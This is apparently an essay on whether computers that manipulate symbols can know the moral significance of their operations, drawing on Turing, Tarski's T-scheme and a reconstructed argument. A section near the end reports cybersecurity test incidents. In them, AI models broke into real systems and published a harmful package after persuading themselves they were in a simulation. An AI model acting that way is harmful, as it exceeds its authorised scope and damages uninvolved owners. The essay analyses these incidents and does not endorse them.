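# Can a computer know the moral significance of what it processes if it only handles symbols?

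## Symbols, truth conditions and moral significance

A digital computer stores symbols and replaces them with other symbols according to rules. The computer identifies the symbols by shape and position, so it can follow the rules whatever the symbols stand for. But whether an action is right or wrong often depends on what the symbols stand for. When a hospital's computer changes a 0 to a 1 in one field of a record, the change may mean that a patient would like the vegetarian lunch, or that she has agreed to surgery when in fact she has refused.

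One argument that computers cannot know the moral significance of what they process draws on the account of truth that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski developed in the 1930s. Roughly, the argument is that a computer handles sentences but does not understand what would make them true. Assessing it requires some knowledge of computing and logic, and care about what "know" and "moral significance" mean.

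### How a computer changes symbols by their form

The standard model of a computer comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing's *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem* (1936). The paper describes an imaginary machine with a paper tape divided into squares, each of which holds one symbol or none. The machine scans one square at a time and is in one of a finite number of states. The state and the scanned symbol together determine what the machine does next. It may print a symbol, erase one, move one square left or right, or change state. Turing wrote that the scanned symbol is the only one of which the machine is "directly aware", but he qualified the phrase with "so to speak" and put it in quotation marks himself.

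One of his examples needs only three rules and a single state, which he called b.

| State | Scanned symbol | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | none | prints 0 | b |
| b | 0 | moves two squares right, prints 1 | b |
| b | 1 | moves two squares right, prints 0 | b |

The tape starts blank, so the top rule applies and the machine prints 0. It is now scanning a 0, so it moves two squares to the right and prints 1. Now it is scanning a 1, so it moves two squares again and prints 0, and so on without end. The result is the sequence 0 1 0 1 0 1 on every other square. (Turing kept the squares in between free for rough notes.)

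The machine would run just as before if we replaced every 0 with a star and every 1 with a cross. Turing put a point in front of the sequence and read it as a binary fraction, which in this case gives the number one third. But Turing and his readers supply that interpretation, and no rule in the table refers to it.

A Turing machine with three rules is far simpler than a hospital's computer, but Turing machines can compute anything that a modern digital computer can, as Bengtsson (2005) explains in a thesis on computation and physics. Turing also showed that one can write out the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols, and that a single "universal" machine with this string on its tape will compute the same sequence as the machine it describes. In a physical computer, the symbols are voltage levels, and transistors change them by switching. Bengtsson observes that people write programs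 for scientific, economic and everyday purposes, but that the programs run on machines that do "purely syntactic symbol shuffling".

People can work in the same way. In *On the Relation of Computing to the World*, Rapaport (2015) recalls first using a spreadsheet in a course he was teaching. His assistant told him to enter a number in each of two cells, then build a formula in a third by typing an equals sign and clicking on the first two. He followed the instructions without knowing that he was adding.

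### Syntax, semantics and interpretation

Syntax is the form of symbols and the rules for changing them, stated without reference to what the symbols mean. It covers more than grammar. William Rapaport, in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), takes the idea from the philosophers Charles Morris and Rudolf Carnap. Carnap called a description formal when it refers only to the kinds of symbols and their order. Turing's table and the rules of proof in logic are both syntax in this sense. For example, one rule of proof lets anyone who has written "A" and "if A then B" write "B", and a person can apply it by matching shapes.

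Semantics is the relation between symbols and what they stand for, including the conditions under which sentences are true. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, gave a homely example: the expression "the father of his country" designates George Washington. No study of the letters in that phrase would lead anyone to Washington. Rapaport puts the difference as a matter of counting. Syntax needs one domain, the symbols, whereas semantics needs two, the symbols and whatever they are about. (He draws the contrast in order to argue that suitable syntax is enough for understanding a language after all, which the philosopher John Searle famously denies.)

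An interpretation connects the two domains by assigning objects and properties to symbols. This gives the sentences built from those symbols truth conditions, which are what has to be the case for the sentences to be true. In a simple logical notation, a capital letter stands for a property and a small letter for a thing that may have it. When "a" stands for snow and "P" for being white, the string "Pa" is true if snow is white. When "a" stands for a certain patient and "P" for having consented to an operation, the string has the same shape but is true if that patient has consented.

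Whether a machine is adding depends on how its symbols are interpreted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* describes a machine that adds two whole numbers under a convention where a row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n. Given a row of four 1s and a row of five 1s, separated by a 0, the machine stops with a row of eight 1s. Under this convention, it has added 3 and 4 to get 7. Under the more obvious convention, where n ones stand for n, it has taken 4 and 5 and produced 8, so it isn't adding. The machine's rules, marks and steps are the same under both conventions.

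In these examples, a human outside the machine interprets its symbols. The examples do not settle the much harder question of whether a machine's symbols could ever have meaning without someone assigning it.

### The T-scheme

Tarski wanted a definition of truth that was exact and still did justice to the ordinary idea that a true sentence fits the facts. He published his work in Polish in 1933, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth*, and the paper of 1944 is a popular restatement. It starts from a single sentence. Under what conditions is "snow is white" true? If snow is white, and not otherwise:

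> "Snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white.

The general pattern is the T-scheme:

> (T) X is true if and only if p.

We replace "p" with any sentence of the language and "X" with a name of that sentence. Tarski counted a definition of truth for a language as adequate if every equivalence of this form follows from it. He called each equivalence a partial definition of truth because it explains what the truth of only one particular sentence consists in.

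The equivalence about snow mentions a sentence on the left and uses it on the right, although it can seem empty because the same three words occur on both sides. The quotation marks on the left turn the words into a name for the sentence, so that side is about the sentence, just as the remark that "snow" has four letters is about the word, while the right side is about snow. Tarski showed this by replacing the quotation with a clumsier name that spells out the sentence by number, as three words, the first consisting of letters 19, 14, 15 and 23 of the English alphabet, and so on. Someone who could count and knew the alphabet could check whether a string fits that description without ever having heard of snow. The sentence on the right can't be replaced in this way, because putting a name there would make the equivalence ungrammatical.

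The same pattern holds for a sentence on which a good deal may depend:

> "The patient has consented" is true if and only if the patient has consented.

The left side mentions a string of four words. A program can find that string in a record, copy it, count its letters, and start another operation whenever it appears. The right side is about something a person did. A record may contain the string even if she refused, or lack it even if she agreed.

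Quoting a foreign sentence makes the difference easier to see:

> "Der Patient hat eingewilligt" is true if and only if the patient has consented.

Tarski allowed for this case, in which the right side translates the sentence named on the left. A reader who knows no German learns something from the equivalence, but would learn nothing if the right side were also in German, because the printed words help only those who already understand them. A computer can store the whole equivalence as one more string of characters. Much therefore depends on what access to the right side requires. Here, having access means being related to a truth condition in a way that lets one think about it and have evidence about whether it holds, which takes more than having the words that state it.

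In the German example, we use English to talk about German. Tarski called the language under discussion the object language and the language used to discuss it the metalanguage. The labels are relative, since we could discuss the English sentence in another language. In the example about snow, English is both the object language and the metalanguage, so the distinction is easy to miss.

Tarski had a strict reason for insisting on it. Suppose that a language contains names for its own sentences and the word "true", and that its speakers can assert every equivalence of the form (T). Such a language will have room for a sentence, call it s, which reads "s is not true". The T-scheme then gives:

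> s is true if and only if s is not true.

This is a contradiction, a version of the liar paradox. Tarski preferred to keep the laws of logic, so he gave up the idea that a language could define truth for itself. The definition has to come from a metalanguage that contains the sentences of the object language (or translations of them), names for those sentences, and logical terms such as "if and only if". The metalanguage's logical part must also be richer than that of the object language. This result is about languages and does not by itself show that human beings rank above machines.

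Tarski cautioned that the problem of defining truth has an exact solution only for languages with an exactly specified structure, such as logicians' formal systems. The solution is only approximate for everyday English, where "the patient" refers to different people in different wards and it may be unclear whether a signature given under sedation counts as consent. These limits matter for any attempt to apply the scheme to computers.

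Tarski also warned against reading the scheme as a theory of evidence. It implies that anyone who asserts that snow is white must be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true, but it implies nothing about when we may assert that snow is white. Likewise, in the hospital, the T-scheme gives the truth condition for "the patient has consented" but no method by which a nurse or a computer could find out whether that condition holds.

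### Moral significance, and three ways of knowing it

The moral significance of an operation is whatever counts for or against carrying it out, whether in the operation itself, its subject matter or its effects. For example, a program might go through a hospital's records and send all those marked with a 1 to a research company.

The moral significance of data may depend on what they represent. Sending a 1 is probably fine if it stands for a patient's agreement to share her record, but it is a serious wrong if it stands for a diagnosis she wants to keep private.

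The output's effects may matter too, and they depend on more than the program. Rapaport once watched a demonstration in which a robot failed to pick up a misplaced block while its program kept running "perfectly".

The symbol processing itself would matter morally if the machine had moral standing, for instance if the processing could hurt it. *Can Machines Be People?* connects this possibility to the question of when our concept of a person properly applies.

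A program's effects can differ morally from its subject matter. A program that indexes the testimony of massacre survivors does useful work, although it deals with terrible things. Software that sets the rate of an intravenous drip may kill someone if it gets one digit wrong, even though it deals only with millilitres per hour.

The word "know" also has weaker and stronger senses. In the weakest sense, knowing which operations lack consent means sorting cases correctly, by any method. In a stronger sense, it means believing, on good evidence, that a particular patient did or did not agree to a particular operation. In the fullest sense, knowing the moral significance of consent means understanding why it matters, and so why operating on the patient against her will would wrong her.

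A computer that sorts cases well may still lack a justified belief about the case at hand. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* describes a hypothetical robot with a flawless ethical reasoner. The robot would still have to translate its low-level perceptions into the morally relevant details that the reasoner takes as input. A mistake in that translation could lead the robot to act wrongly, even if the reasoner judged correctly from the input it received.

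Johansson (2010), in *The Functional Morality of Robots*, holds that we cannot decide who has a semantic understanding of a moral situation and who has only a syntactic one. She would judge robots as we judge people, by their behaviour and the reasons they give. But her claim is about what we can find out, and it does not make sorting the same as understanding. A computer with an accurate register of consent forms can sort operations correctly using syntax alone, so the argument from Tarski's scheme has force only if it concerns justified belief or understanding.

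## The argument from the missing side of the T-scheme

According to the argument from the T-scheme, a computer has the quoted sentence on the left of Tarski's equivalence but not the condition on the right, so it can't tell whether what it does is moral. The argument has no known author in this wording, although several philosophers have defended parts of it. The following version is a reconstruction:

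1. A computer's operations depend only on the form of its symbols.
2. The form of symbols does not fix what they stand for.
3. Whether an operation is moral depends on what its symbols stand for.
4. Knowing whether an operation is moral requires access to what its symbols stand for.
5. Therefore, a computer cannot know whether its operations are moral.

### Reasons for accepting the premises

Premise 1 comes from Turing's account of computing, in which the machine's state and the scanned symbol determine every step. For this reason, Ellerman (1995), in *The Semantics Differentiation of Minds and Machines*, calls computers "syntactical engines". A computer also has a weight, and its symbols may mean something to its users. *Interaction and resistance* (2016) accommodates both facts by describing a computer on three levels: the circuits, the algorithm they carry out, and the content that the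 symbols represent. On this view, computation belongs only to the algorithm level, and the content does not affect how the machine runs.

Rapaport asks whether an algorithm is only its form, or whether it also has a purpose that we can express only by talking about the outside world. A program that schedules surgery seems to have such a purpose, yet surgery would not appear in a list of its symbol changes. But even if the purpose is part of the algorithm, it doesn't alter which symbol the computer writes next, which is all premise 1 requires.

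For premise 2, *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) gives the example of an XOR gate, a small circuit with two inputs and one output.

| First input | Second input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If 1 stands for "true", the output shows whether exactly one of two statements is true. If 1 stands for the number one, the output is the last digit of a sum in binary, where one plus one is 10. The switches work the same way on either reading.

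Ellerman illustrates such readings with a Turing machine that adds a single 1 to the end of a row of 1s. If n + 1 ones again stand for the number n, the machine adds one to any number. But if we swap two meanings, so that the row for 3 stands for 4 and the row for 4 stands for 3, the machine produces 4 when given 2, and 3 when given 4. We could reassign the numbers in infinitely many other ways, and each would give a different function. Ellerman concludes that a computer by itself cannot add, which he admits sounds absurd.

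An example from Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004) supports premise 3. Stahl imagines pushing an old lady off the pavement into the road. He might be saving her from a reckless skater, doing what she asked, or trying to get her killed by a lorry. A record that contained only "pushed: yes" would be the same in all three cases.

Premise 3 isn't true of every operation, because some, such as setting the rate of a drip, matter morally through their effects. But knowing what a wrong rate would do requires being able to think about the pump and the patient. We could therefore replace "what the symbols stand for" with "facts beyond the symbols" without changing the argument's structure.

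Premise 4 looks like common sense. Someone who can't consider whether a patient agreed to surgery can hardly know that operating on her would be wrong because she refused.

### The step that the premises leave out

The conclusion doesn't yet follow, because premise 1 is about what a computer's operations depend on, whereas premise 4 is about what a knower needs access to. If a filing clerk is told to shred the red folders and keep the blue ones, what she does depends only on the colours, but she may still know that the red folders contain evidence of a crime.

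To rule out the same possibility for computers, the argument needs a linking premise:

> (L) If a computer's operations depend only on the form of its symbols, it has access only to that form and to whatever the form determines.

The argument is now valid. By premise 1 and L, a computer has access only to form and what form fixes. By premise 2, this doesn't include what its symbols stand for. By premise 4, it therefore can't know whether its operations are moral. The derivation doesn't use premise 3, although premise 3 is a reason to believe premise 4.

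Defenders of the argument will reply that the clerk has a life outside the filing rules, while a computer has nothing besides its operations. John Searle argues similarly in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that because programs are purely formal and minds have content, a program "by itself" cannot constitute a mind. But the machine running the program is a physical object with a history. It may have cameras, and people may correct its mistakes. L requires the stronger claim that none of this gives the machine access to what its symbols stand for. The best-known attempt to support that claim is Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows a program for answering questions in a language he doesn't understand. Critics reply that nerve cells don't respond to meanings either, so a similar premise about brains would leave human beings without access too.

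Much of the dispute is therefore about L, which is easy to overlook because the original premises don't state it.

### Both sides are strings

Computers are not literally missing a side of the T-scheme. A very short program can produce the right side of an equivalence from the left by deleting the quotation marks and the words "is true". If the quoted sentence is in German, the program can look up an English translation in a table. It can also store the whole equivalence. The argument would therefore fail if its claim were only that computers lack the words on the right.

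A computer can even work out whether a sentence is true in a model, which is a formal description of a situation. Suppose a model consists of a list of patients and a list of those who have consented. The program finds "Jones" on the second list and reports that "Jones has consented" is true in the model. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) suggests that computers could in principle apply such methods to "thick" moral words too, such as "cruel", which both describe and evaluate an action. This would work only if we could state exactly what such words mean and if sentences containing them were true or false.

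But the lists are made of symbols as well, and Jones's name on a list is not her agreement to an operation. Ellerman discusses the same move in logic, where we can describe the relation between a sentence and its model in another formal language, set theory, and then derive results about it by rule. He calls this "syntactic ascent". It lets us represent the relation between words and things formally, but the representation is another set of symbols that needs an interpretation.

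Premise 4 must therefore concern the condition, not the words that state it. It also can't require having the condition inside one's head, since nobody has snow in their head. Being able to think about snow and having evidence of its colour would be enough.

The British philosopher John Foster raised a related difficulty in 1976, in "Meaning and Truth Theory". The American philosopher Donald Davidson had proposed that a theory of truth for a language could also serve as a theory of meaning. The theory would have equivalences like Tarski's among its theorems, and someone who knew them would be able to understand the language. Foster objected that someone could know the theorems of a true theory and still not know what the sentences mean. The phrase "if and only if" requires only that both sides be true or both be false, so this equivalence is correct:

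> "Snow is white" is true if and only if grass is green.

A person who had learned this, and knew no other English, might well conclude that the sentence was about grass. Even a theorem whose right-hand side gives the sentence's meaning doesn't state that it does. Davidson replied that an interpreter must also know that the theory meets further constraints, which exclude pairings like the one above.

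Foster's imaginary learner at least understands the right side of each theorem. If a reliable logician vouches for an equivalence written in Polish, someone who doesn't read Polish can know that it is true without knowing what it states. A computer that stores only true equivalences might be no better off than that person.

Foster's objection also bears on computers that do respond to the world. Suppose that patients at a certain hospital sign form 12 when they agree to surgery and never otherwise. Then this equivalence is correct for every patient there:

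> "The patient has consented" is true if and only if there is a signature on the patient's form 12.

A computer that checks for signatures could sort every case of consent correctly until a worried son signs for his mother without asking her. The computer was tracking signatures, which had happened to coincide with consent, the morally important condition. Its perfect record up to that day doesn't show that it had access to consent itself.

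The left side of the T-scheme names a sentence of a language, not just a row of characters, so it also matters whether a computer's output is a sentence. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) considers the string "Madrid is the capital of Spain", produced by the chatbot Claude, without assuming that it is a sentence. There are good reasons to think that chatbots lack the intentions that orthodox theories of language require for meaning. The paper's title nevertheless describes their output as meaningful. Even if it is, it doesn't follow that the output means anything to the chatbot. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* makes this distinction with a washing machine that displays the word "End", which is meaningful to the owner but not to the machine.

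### What "depends", "access" and "know" mean

The word "depends" has different meanings in premises 1 and 3. In premise 1, it refers to what causes the computer to write one symbol rather than another, while in premise 3 it refers to what makes an operation right or wrong. Someone who misses this difference may think that a computer's operations cannot be connected to anything that matters morally.

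But suppose a patient taps "I agree" on a screen, which sets a field in her record to 1. The computer's next step depends directly on the 1. If she had refused, the field would have contained a 0 and the computer would have done something else, so the step also depends indirectly on her decision. Premise 1 is true only of how the computer responds to the symbols it already has, not of how it came to have them.

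Ellerman denies that a causal connection of this sort can supply meaning. He borrows the philosopher Fred Dretske's example of a car's fuel gauge. A needle pointing to "Empty" means that the tank is empty, even if a fault in the gauge caused the reading. If a reading meant whatever caused it, gauges could never be wrong. Ellerman writes that transducers, which are devices that turn a physical quantity into a signal, "transmit causes, not meanings." His example refutes the idea that a symbol means whatever caused it on a particular occasion, but it leaves open whether a symbol could mean what causes it when everything is working properly.

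Ellerman finds that an argument on the other side also shifts between two senses of a word, "program". The argument is that computers have goals of their own because they run programs, and programs seek goals. But only the program as we interpret it seeks goals, while the computer runs a set of rules for changing symbols.

"Access" can mean being able to think about a condition, or having evidence that it holds. Knowledge requires both, but premises 1 and 2 challenge only the first. A surgeon who sees a skilfully forged consent form understands what consent is but has been misled about whether this patient gave it. *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* argues that people could likewise trick even a robot with a flawless ethical reasoner into acting wrongly. A computer with a good forgery detector might receive better signals about consent than the surgeon does, but the argument's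 defenders would still deny that it could think about consent.

The argument depends even more on what "know" means. If knowing is only sorting cases correctly, premise 4 is false, because the computer that checks form 12 can do that.

If knowing means having a justified belief, the premise is more plausible but still has exceptions. Suppose a trustworthy supervisor tells a hospital courier that he may take a sealed box to another ward. The courier seems to know that delivering the box is permissible, although he doesn't know what is inside. A computer could receive a similar assurance, for instance a field marked "permitted". But the courier understands what permission is, while for the computer "permitted" is one more symbol. Defenders of the argument could therefore accept the courier's case and apply the argument to the word "permitted".

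Premise 4 is strongest if knowing means understanding why an operation is wrong. The courier doesn't have this kind of knowledge. He couldn't explain why the delivery is permissible, or notice that it was no longer permissible once someone put a stolen drug in the box.

### The closest published arguments

Ellerman argues for premises 1 and 2 and, in effect, for L, but he says nothing about morality. Stahl comes closest to making the whole argument. He defines information as data with meaning and holds that a moral agent needs information about the situation, the norms and the likely outcomes. In his view, computers process data but miss their meaning, so they can't be moral agents. He tests this against theories on which moral statements are true or false because he expects computers to do best under those.

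Stahl relies more on relevance than on the form of symbols. When he pushes the old lady, countless facts are true of the situation. Perhaps a bird startled him, or a drug had affected his judgment. He argues that no algorithm can settle in advance which of these facts matter, and that people can tell only because they are part of the situation. Following the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, he holds that the meaning of a word lies in its use. On this account, a computer would have to take part in moral discussion to understand it, but would have to understand it to take part. Humans face the same problem and overcome it by growing up among other people.

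Stahl therefore leaves room for a machine to do the same, if it had a body and could learn. He restricts his claim to the computers of his day and says it would be difficult to prove that computers will never understand meaning, so he doesn't accept L as a truth about all computers. Later writers don't always keep this restriction. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, for example, cites him for the view that robots "will be unable to capture the meaning of information".

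Stahl and Ellerman also disagree about whether a lack of meaning would show in what computers do. Stahl expected it to, and thought computers were unlikely to pass a Moral Turing Test any time soon. In this test, a judge discusses morality with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. He thought a computer would fail because passing would require it to understand the situations under discussion.

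Ellerman, by contrast, places no limit on what a computer might do. He draws an analogy with the completeness theorem in logic. A formula is valid if it is true under every interpretation (semantics), and it is a theorem if we can derive it by rules that depend only on the shapes of symbols (syntax). In a standard system of logic, the valid formulas are exactly the theorems, but validity and derivability are still different properties. Similarly, he argues, a computer might match a person's answers exactly without working from meaning as the person does.

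A computer that passed the Moral Turing Test would therefore count against Stahl's reasoning but not against Ellerman's. No future success of computers would count against Ellerman's reasoning, but their failures can't support it either. He rests his case on the definition of a Turing machine, which establishes premise 1 but not L. The definition covers how a machine changes symbols and leaves open whether anything else about the machine could connect those symbols with the world.

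Ruffo (2012), in *The robot, a stranger to ethics*, concludes, much as the argument from the T-scheme does, that a robot cannot determine whether the actions its program prescribes are moral. But she doesn't mention Tarski or the difference between syntax and semantics. She argues instead that a robot isn't free and can't examine its own program critically. In her view, a robot cannot rebel against its programming, unlike even a slave in antiquity, who could decide to disobey and risk punishment.

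Ruffo's objection is independent of the argument from the T-scheme. Suppose a robot fully understood what consent is but had no choice about following its program. Ruffo would deny that it was a moral agent, but the argument from the T-scheme would give no reason to doubt that it knew its orders were wrong.

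## One program, two moral situations

According to premise 2 of the argument, the form of symbols doesn't determine what they stand for, and according to premise 3, whether an operation is moral depends on what its symbols stand for. A circuit with two inputs and one output is enough to test both premises.

Suppose a hospital keeps a file about a kidney donor and the recipient, and a researcher asks for a copy. The donor and recipient each answer by pressing a switch that sends a high or low voltage to the circuit. The output is high only if both inputs are high.

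| Donor's input | Recipient's input | Output | If high means "consents" and "release" | If high means "refuses" and "withhold" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | Both consent; file goes out | Both refuse; file stays |
| high | low | low | Only the donor consents; file stays | Only the recipient consents; file goes out |
| low | high | low | Only the recipient consents; file stays | Only the donor consents; file goes out |
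| low | low | low | Both refuse; file stays | Both consent; file goes out |

The circuit works identically on both readings. On the first, the hospital releases the file only if both people agree. On the second, one person's agreement is enough, so the hospital may hand over the donor's medical history even though he refused.

We can't get rid of the second reading by building a larger circuit. By one of De Morgan's laws, "not both refuse" is equivalent to "at least one consents", so swapping the meanings of high and low turns an "and" into an "or". Making the same swap throughout a circuit of any size turns every "and" into an "or" and vice versa, and the new reading is as consistent as the old one.

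We can also read the inputs by one convention and the output by another. If high means "consents" at the input but "withhold" at the output, the file goes out unless both people consent. If high means "refuses" at the input and "release" at the output, the file goes out only when both refuse. Rapaport points out that mixed conventions are common. A translation program, for example, may take in Chinese and give out English. He also borrows an arithmetical case from the philosopher Michael Rescorla, in which a Turing machine doubles a row of strokes. If n + 1 strokes stand for the number n in the input but n strokes do in the output, the machine computes 2n + 2, not 2n.

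Someone might object that the consent circuit supports premise 3 only because a high output opens the file in one hospital and keeps it shut in the other. The moral difference would then come from the output's effects, and what the symbols stand for would be irrelevant.

But suppose two hospitals have the same switches, wiring and locks, so that pressing both buttons always releases the file. In the first hospital, the buttons say "I agree". In the second, they say "I refuse" because a technician attached labels meant for another machine. If both patients there press their buttons to keep the file private, they release it. Every physical step from the finger to the file is the same in both hospitals, but the patients press to agree in the first and to refuse in the second. The objection therefore does not refute Premise 3.

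### Chess or the Six Day War

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave a more dramatic example in "Tom Swift and His Procedural Grandmother" (1978), following a suggestion by fellow philosopher Georges Rey. As Rapaport reports it, one computer simulates the Six Day War, which Israel fought against its Arab neighbours in 1967, and another simulates a game of chess, yet both go through exactly the same internal steps.

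This example supports premise 2 better than premise 3. A historian's simulation of a past war harms nobody, and neither does a game of chess. The moral difference appears when someone acts on the output. For instance, if a general uses the machine to decide where to send his tanks, a tank crew might die because of a string that would only have lost a bishop in chess.

Fodor's example is imaginary, but Rapaport mentions similar real cases. A method for analysing X-ray diffraction data also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. The mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn once overheard some chemists discussing a molecular structure that puzzled them, and thought they were talking about lattice theory, a branch of mathematics. Everything they said made sense to him as lattice theory. He told them the solution in terms of lattices, which they understood as chemistry.

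Cryptography suggests a limit to such coincidences. A long message in a simple cipher usually has only one sensible decipherment. By the same reasoning, a large program full of detail about chess may have no sensible reading about war, in which case its form would narrow down what it is about.

This is a fair point against anyone who thinks symbols can mean anything. But a decipherment makes sense only to someone who already knows what messages are usually about, and the cipher text doesn't supply that knowledge. The point also doesn't rule out readings that keep the whole pattern of symbols and swap only the things they refer to. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an entire language could be reinterpreted this way.

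A person could run Fodor's program by hand without knowing whether it was about chess or war, just as Rapaport filled in his spreadsheet without knowing that he was adding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Turing wrote a chess program in 1948 for a "paper machine", a person who follows written instructions and need not know that they are about chess. Turing had also written instructions for the clerks who helped decipher German military messages in the Second World War, and they didn't need to know what their work was for.

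The same encyclopedia entry imagines Searle's man in the room unknowingly running the program of a giant robot that smashes much of Tokyo. According to the entry, he isn't guilty of homicide because he isn't the agent who did it. He also has the simpler excuse that he didn't know about the robot. If someone told him that he was running its program and he carried on, we would judge him very differently, although he would be following the same rules.

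### What fixes the subject when the program does not

Philosophers disagree about whether a program's subject matter is part of the program. Gualtiero Piccinini holds an internal account, which identifies a program by its instructions alone, so for him the chess program and the war program are the same. On an external account, the program's surroundings also count, so there are two programs. Carol Cleland defends this view with the example of a recipe for hollandaise sauce. Suppose that mixing eggs and oil makes a sauce on Earth but only a mess on the Moon. For Piccinini, a program that follows the recipe works equally well in both places, but for Cleland it does what it is supposed to do only on Earth.

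Rapaport separates two questions that are confused in this dispute. "Which Turing machine is this?" has a single answer, determined by the machine's instructions. "What does this machine do?" has one answer in terms of symbols and another for each interpretation of them. He illustrates the difference with Piccinini's example of a loom, which weaves the same pattern whatever thread we use. It can weave the pattern of an American flag in puce, purple and plum thread, but an actual flag requires red, white and blue thread.

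To judge whether its release program is acceptable, a hospital has to ask what the program does there. So we need the external facts to make ethical judgments, even if Piccinini is right about how to count programs.

Several kinds of external fact may matter: where the inputs come from, where the outputs go, the machine's history, and the purposes of its designers and users. Purposes also help determine what a person is doing. The philosopher Ned Block observes that the same series of motions may be throwing if it has one mental cause and a dance to shake off ants if it has another.

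These facts can give a signal conflicting meanings. In the hospital with the wrong labels, the designers intended a high voltage to mean consent, but the patients pressed the button to refuse. If the designers' purpose determines what the voltage means, the circuit received false information. If the patients' use determines it, the information was true and the circuit acted on it disastrously.

We don't need to settle this to know that the hospital has wronged the patients, because their file went out even though they refused. The designers' purposes and the machine's history matter more for assigning blame, since a careless technician deserves a different response from a manager who ordered the wrong labels on purpose. Premise 3 is more plausible if "what the symbols stand for" includes all of these facts than if it means a single official interpretation.

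Rescorla imagines two computers that run the same program for finding the largest number that divides two others exactly. One uses decimal numerals, and the other uses base 13. Given "115" and "20", the decimal computer correctly prints "5". But in base 13, these numerals stand for 187 and 26, whose only common divisor is 1, so "5" would be wrong. Rescorla concludes that only the decimal computer is running a program for finding common divisors.

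Rapaport replies that, in a closely related programming language, two settings control the base in which the computer reads and prints numerals. When both are set to 13, the same code gives the right answer, and the base the users write in is now part of the machine's state.

We could similarly add a third wire to the consent circuit, with a voltage that records whether "high" means consent or refusal. The circuit could then apply the right rule in either hospital. But someone has to decide what each voltage on the third wire means, and we could swap those meanings too. The device would be more useful, but it would still depend on outside facts.

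Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's, argues that an algorithm includes its purpose. Rapaport counters with an example from the science writer Brian Hayes, who describes the behaviour of ants in two ways. The first description gives the ants a purpose, which is to create a graveyard by gathering all their dead in one place. The second consists of two rules. An ant that finds a dead ant picks it up if it is carrying nothing, and if it is already carrying a dead ant, it puts that one down beside the other. The ants need only the rules, but the purpose helps us understand what they are doing.

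The ants matter for the argument from the T-scheme because we can correctly describe a system's purpose even if the system doesn't grasp it. Even if the hospital's wiring, history and staff determine that a voltage stands for consent, we still have to ask whether this gives the circuit access to consent. Causal theories of meaning try to answer that question.

### A test or a live system

AI systems that operate other computers face a version of this problem when they must tell a test from a live system. Commands that are harmless in an isolated copy of a company's network may be criminal on the real one.

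Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives three examples. Anthropic was testing whether its Claude models could break into computers and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions described the setting as a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online because Anthropic and the firm that helped to run the tests had misunderstood each other. After OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs. It found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, belonging to three organisations in all.

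The T-scheme describes the models' position quite well:

> "There is no internet access" is true if and only if there is no internet access.

The models' instructions included a statement to this effect, but the condition on the right side didn't hold. The three models had other evidence, though, and handled it differently.

The first model, Claude Opus 4.7, was looking for a fictional company whose computers it could break into without harming anyone. A real company's website happened to have the same name. In four runs, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company, and attacked it, assuming it was the intended target. The model eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but it never stopped for that reason. In two of the runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

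Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package on a public site where programmers download code. Early in the run, it had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. It didn't recognise the certificates that authenticated the sites it visited, although they were genuine, and it took the 2026 date on the computers as proof that someone had staged the situation. When automatic scanners began to install the package, the model assumed they were part of the simulation, but the package ran on 15 real systems.

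The third model, which Anthropic had built for internal research, also assumed that the real computers it reached were simulated and that its actions were harmless. Later in the run, it noticed that a computer it had broken into belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

We shouldn't draw general conclusions about AI models from these incidents, which Anthropic cautions were not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also says the models' task was hard because tests of this kind often contain realistic details, so a realistic target isn't clear evidence of a live system. Still, it thinks the trouble Mythos 5 had to take to publish its package would probably have alerted a human participant.

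The models' beliefs are also less certain than Anthropic's first account suggests. In July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the faulty test environment and the false belief it had produced. In September, Anthropic published a further assessment. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says this assessment contradicts the July explanation. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that it covers a fourth incident, which took place in January but which Anthropic didn't find until August.

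In its July account, Anthropic wrote that the line between an aligned action and a harmful one depends on how the model understands its situation. An aligned action is roughly one that fits the intentions and values the developers want the model to follow. Anthropic's claim seems right about how to assess the model, but wrong about harm. The 15 systems were real, so their owners would have suffered the same intrusion whether or not Mythos 5 believed it was in a simulation.

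The incidents therefore support premise 3. They are harder to use in support of the argument's conclusion, because the third model correctly judged its situation from the signals it received. A defender of the argument can reply that the model only produced the correct string, "the target is real", and stopped as a result. But on this view, even a model that made no mistakes would lack access to what its symbols stand for, so the third model's earlier mistakes can't be evidence that computers lack that access.

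### When the computation itself might matter

Premise 3 may have an exception. Pain matters morally wherever it occurs. If running a certain computation were enough to produce pain, running it would matter morally because of its structure, whatever its symbols meant. If such a computation put one of Fodor's two computers in pain, the other would be in pain too, because it goes through the same steps.

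The theory behind this possibility is functionalism, which defines mental states by their causal role in a system. A doorstop is anything that holds a door open, whatever it is made of. Similarly, functionalists hold that pain is whatever state has the right causes, such as injury, and the right effects, such as distress and avoidance. One attraction of the theory is that it allows creatures with very different bodies from ours to feel pain. Computational functionalism defines mental states by their role in processing information, so on this view a suitably programmed computer could be in pain.

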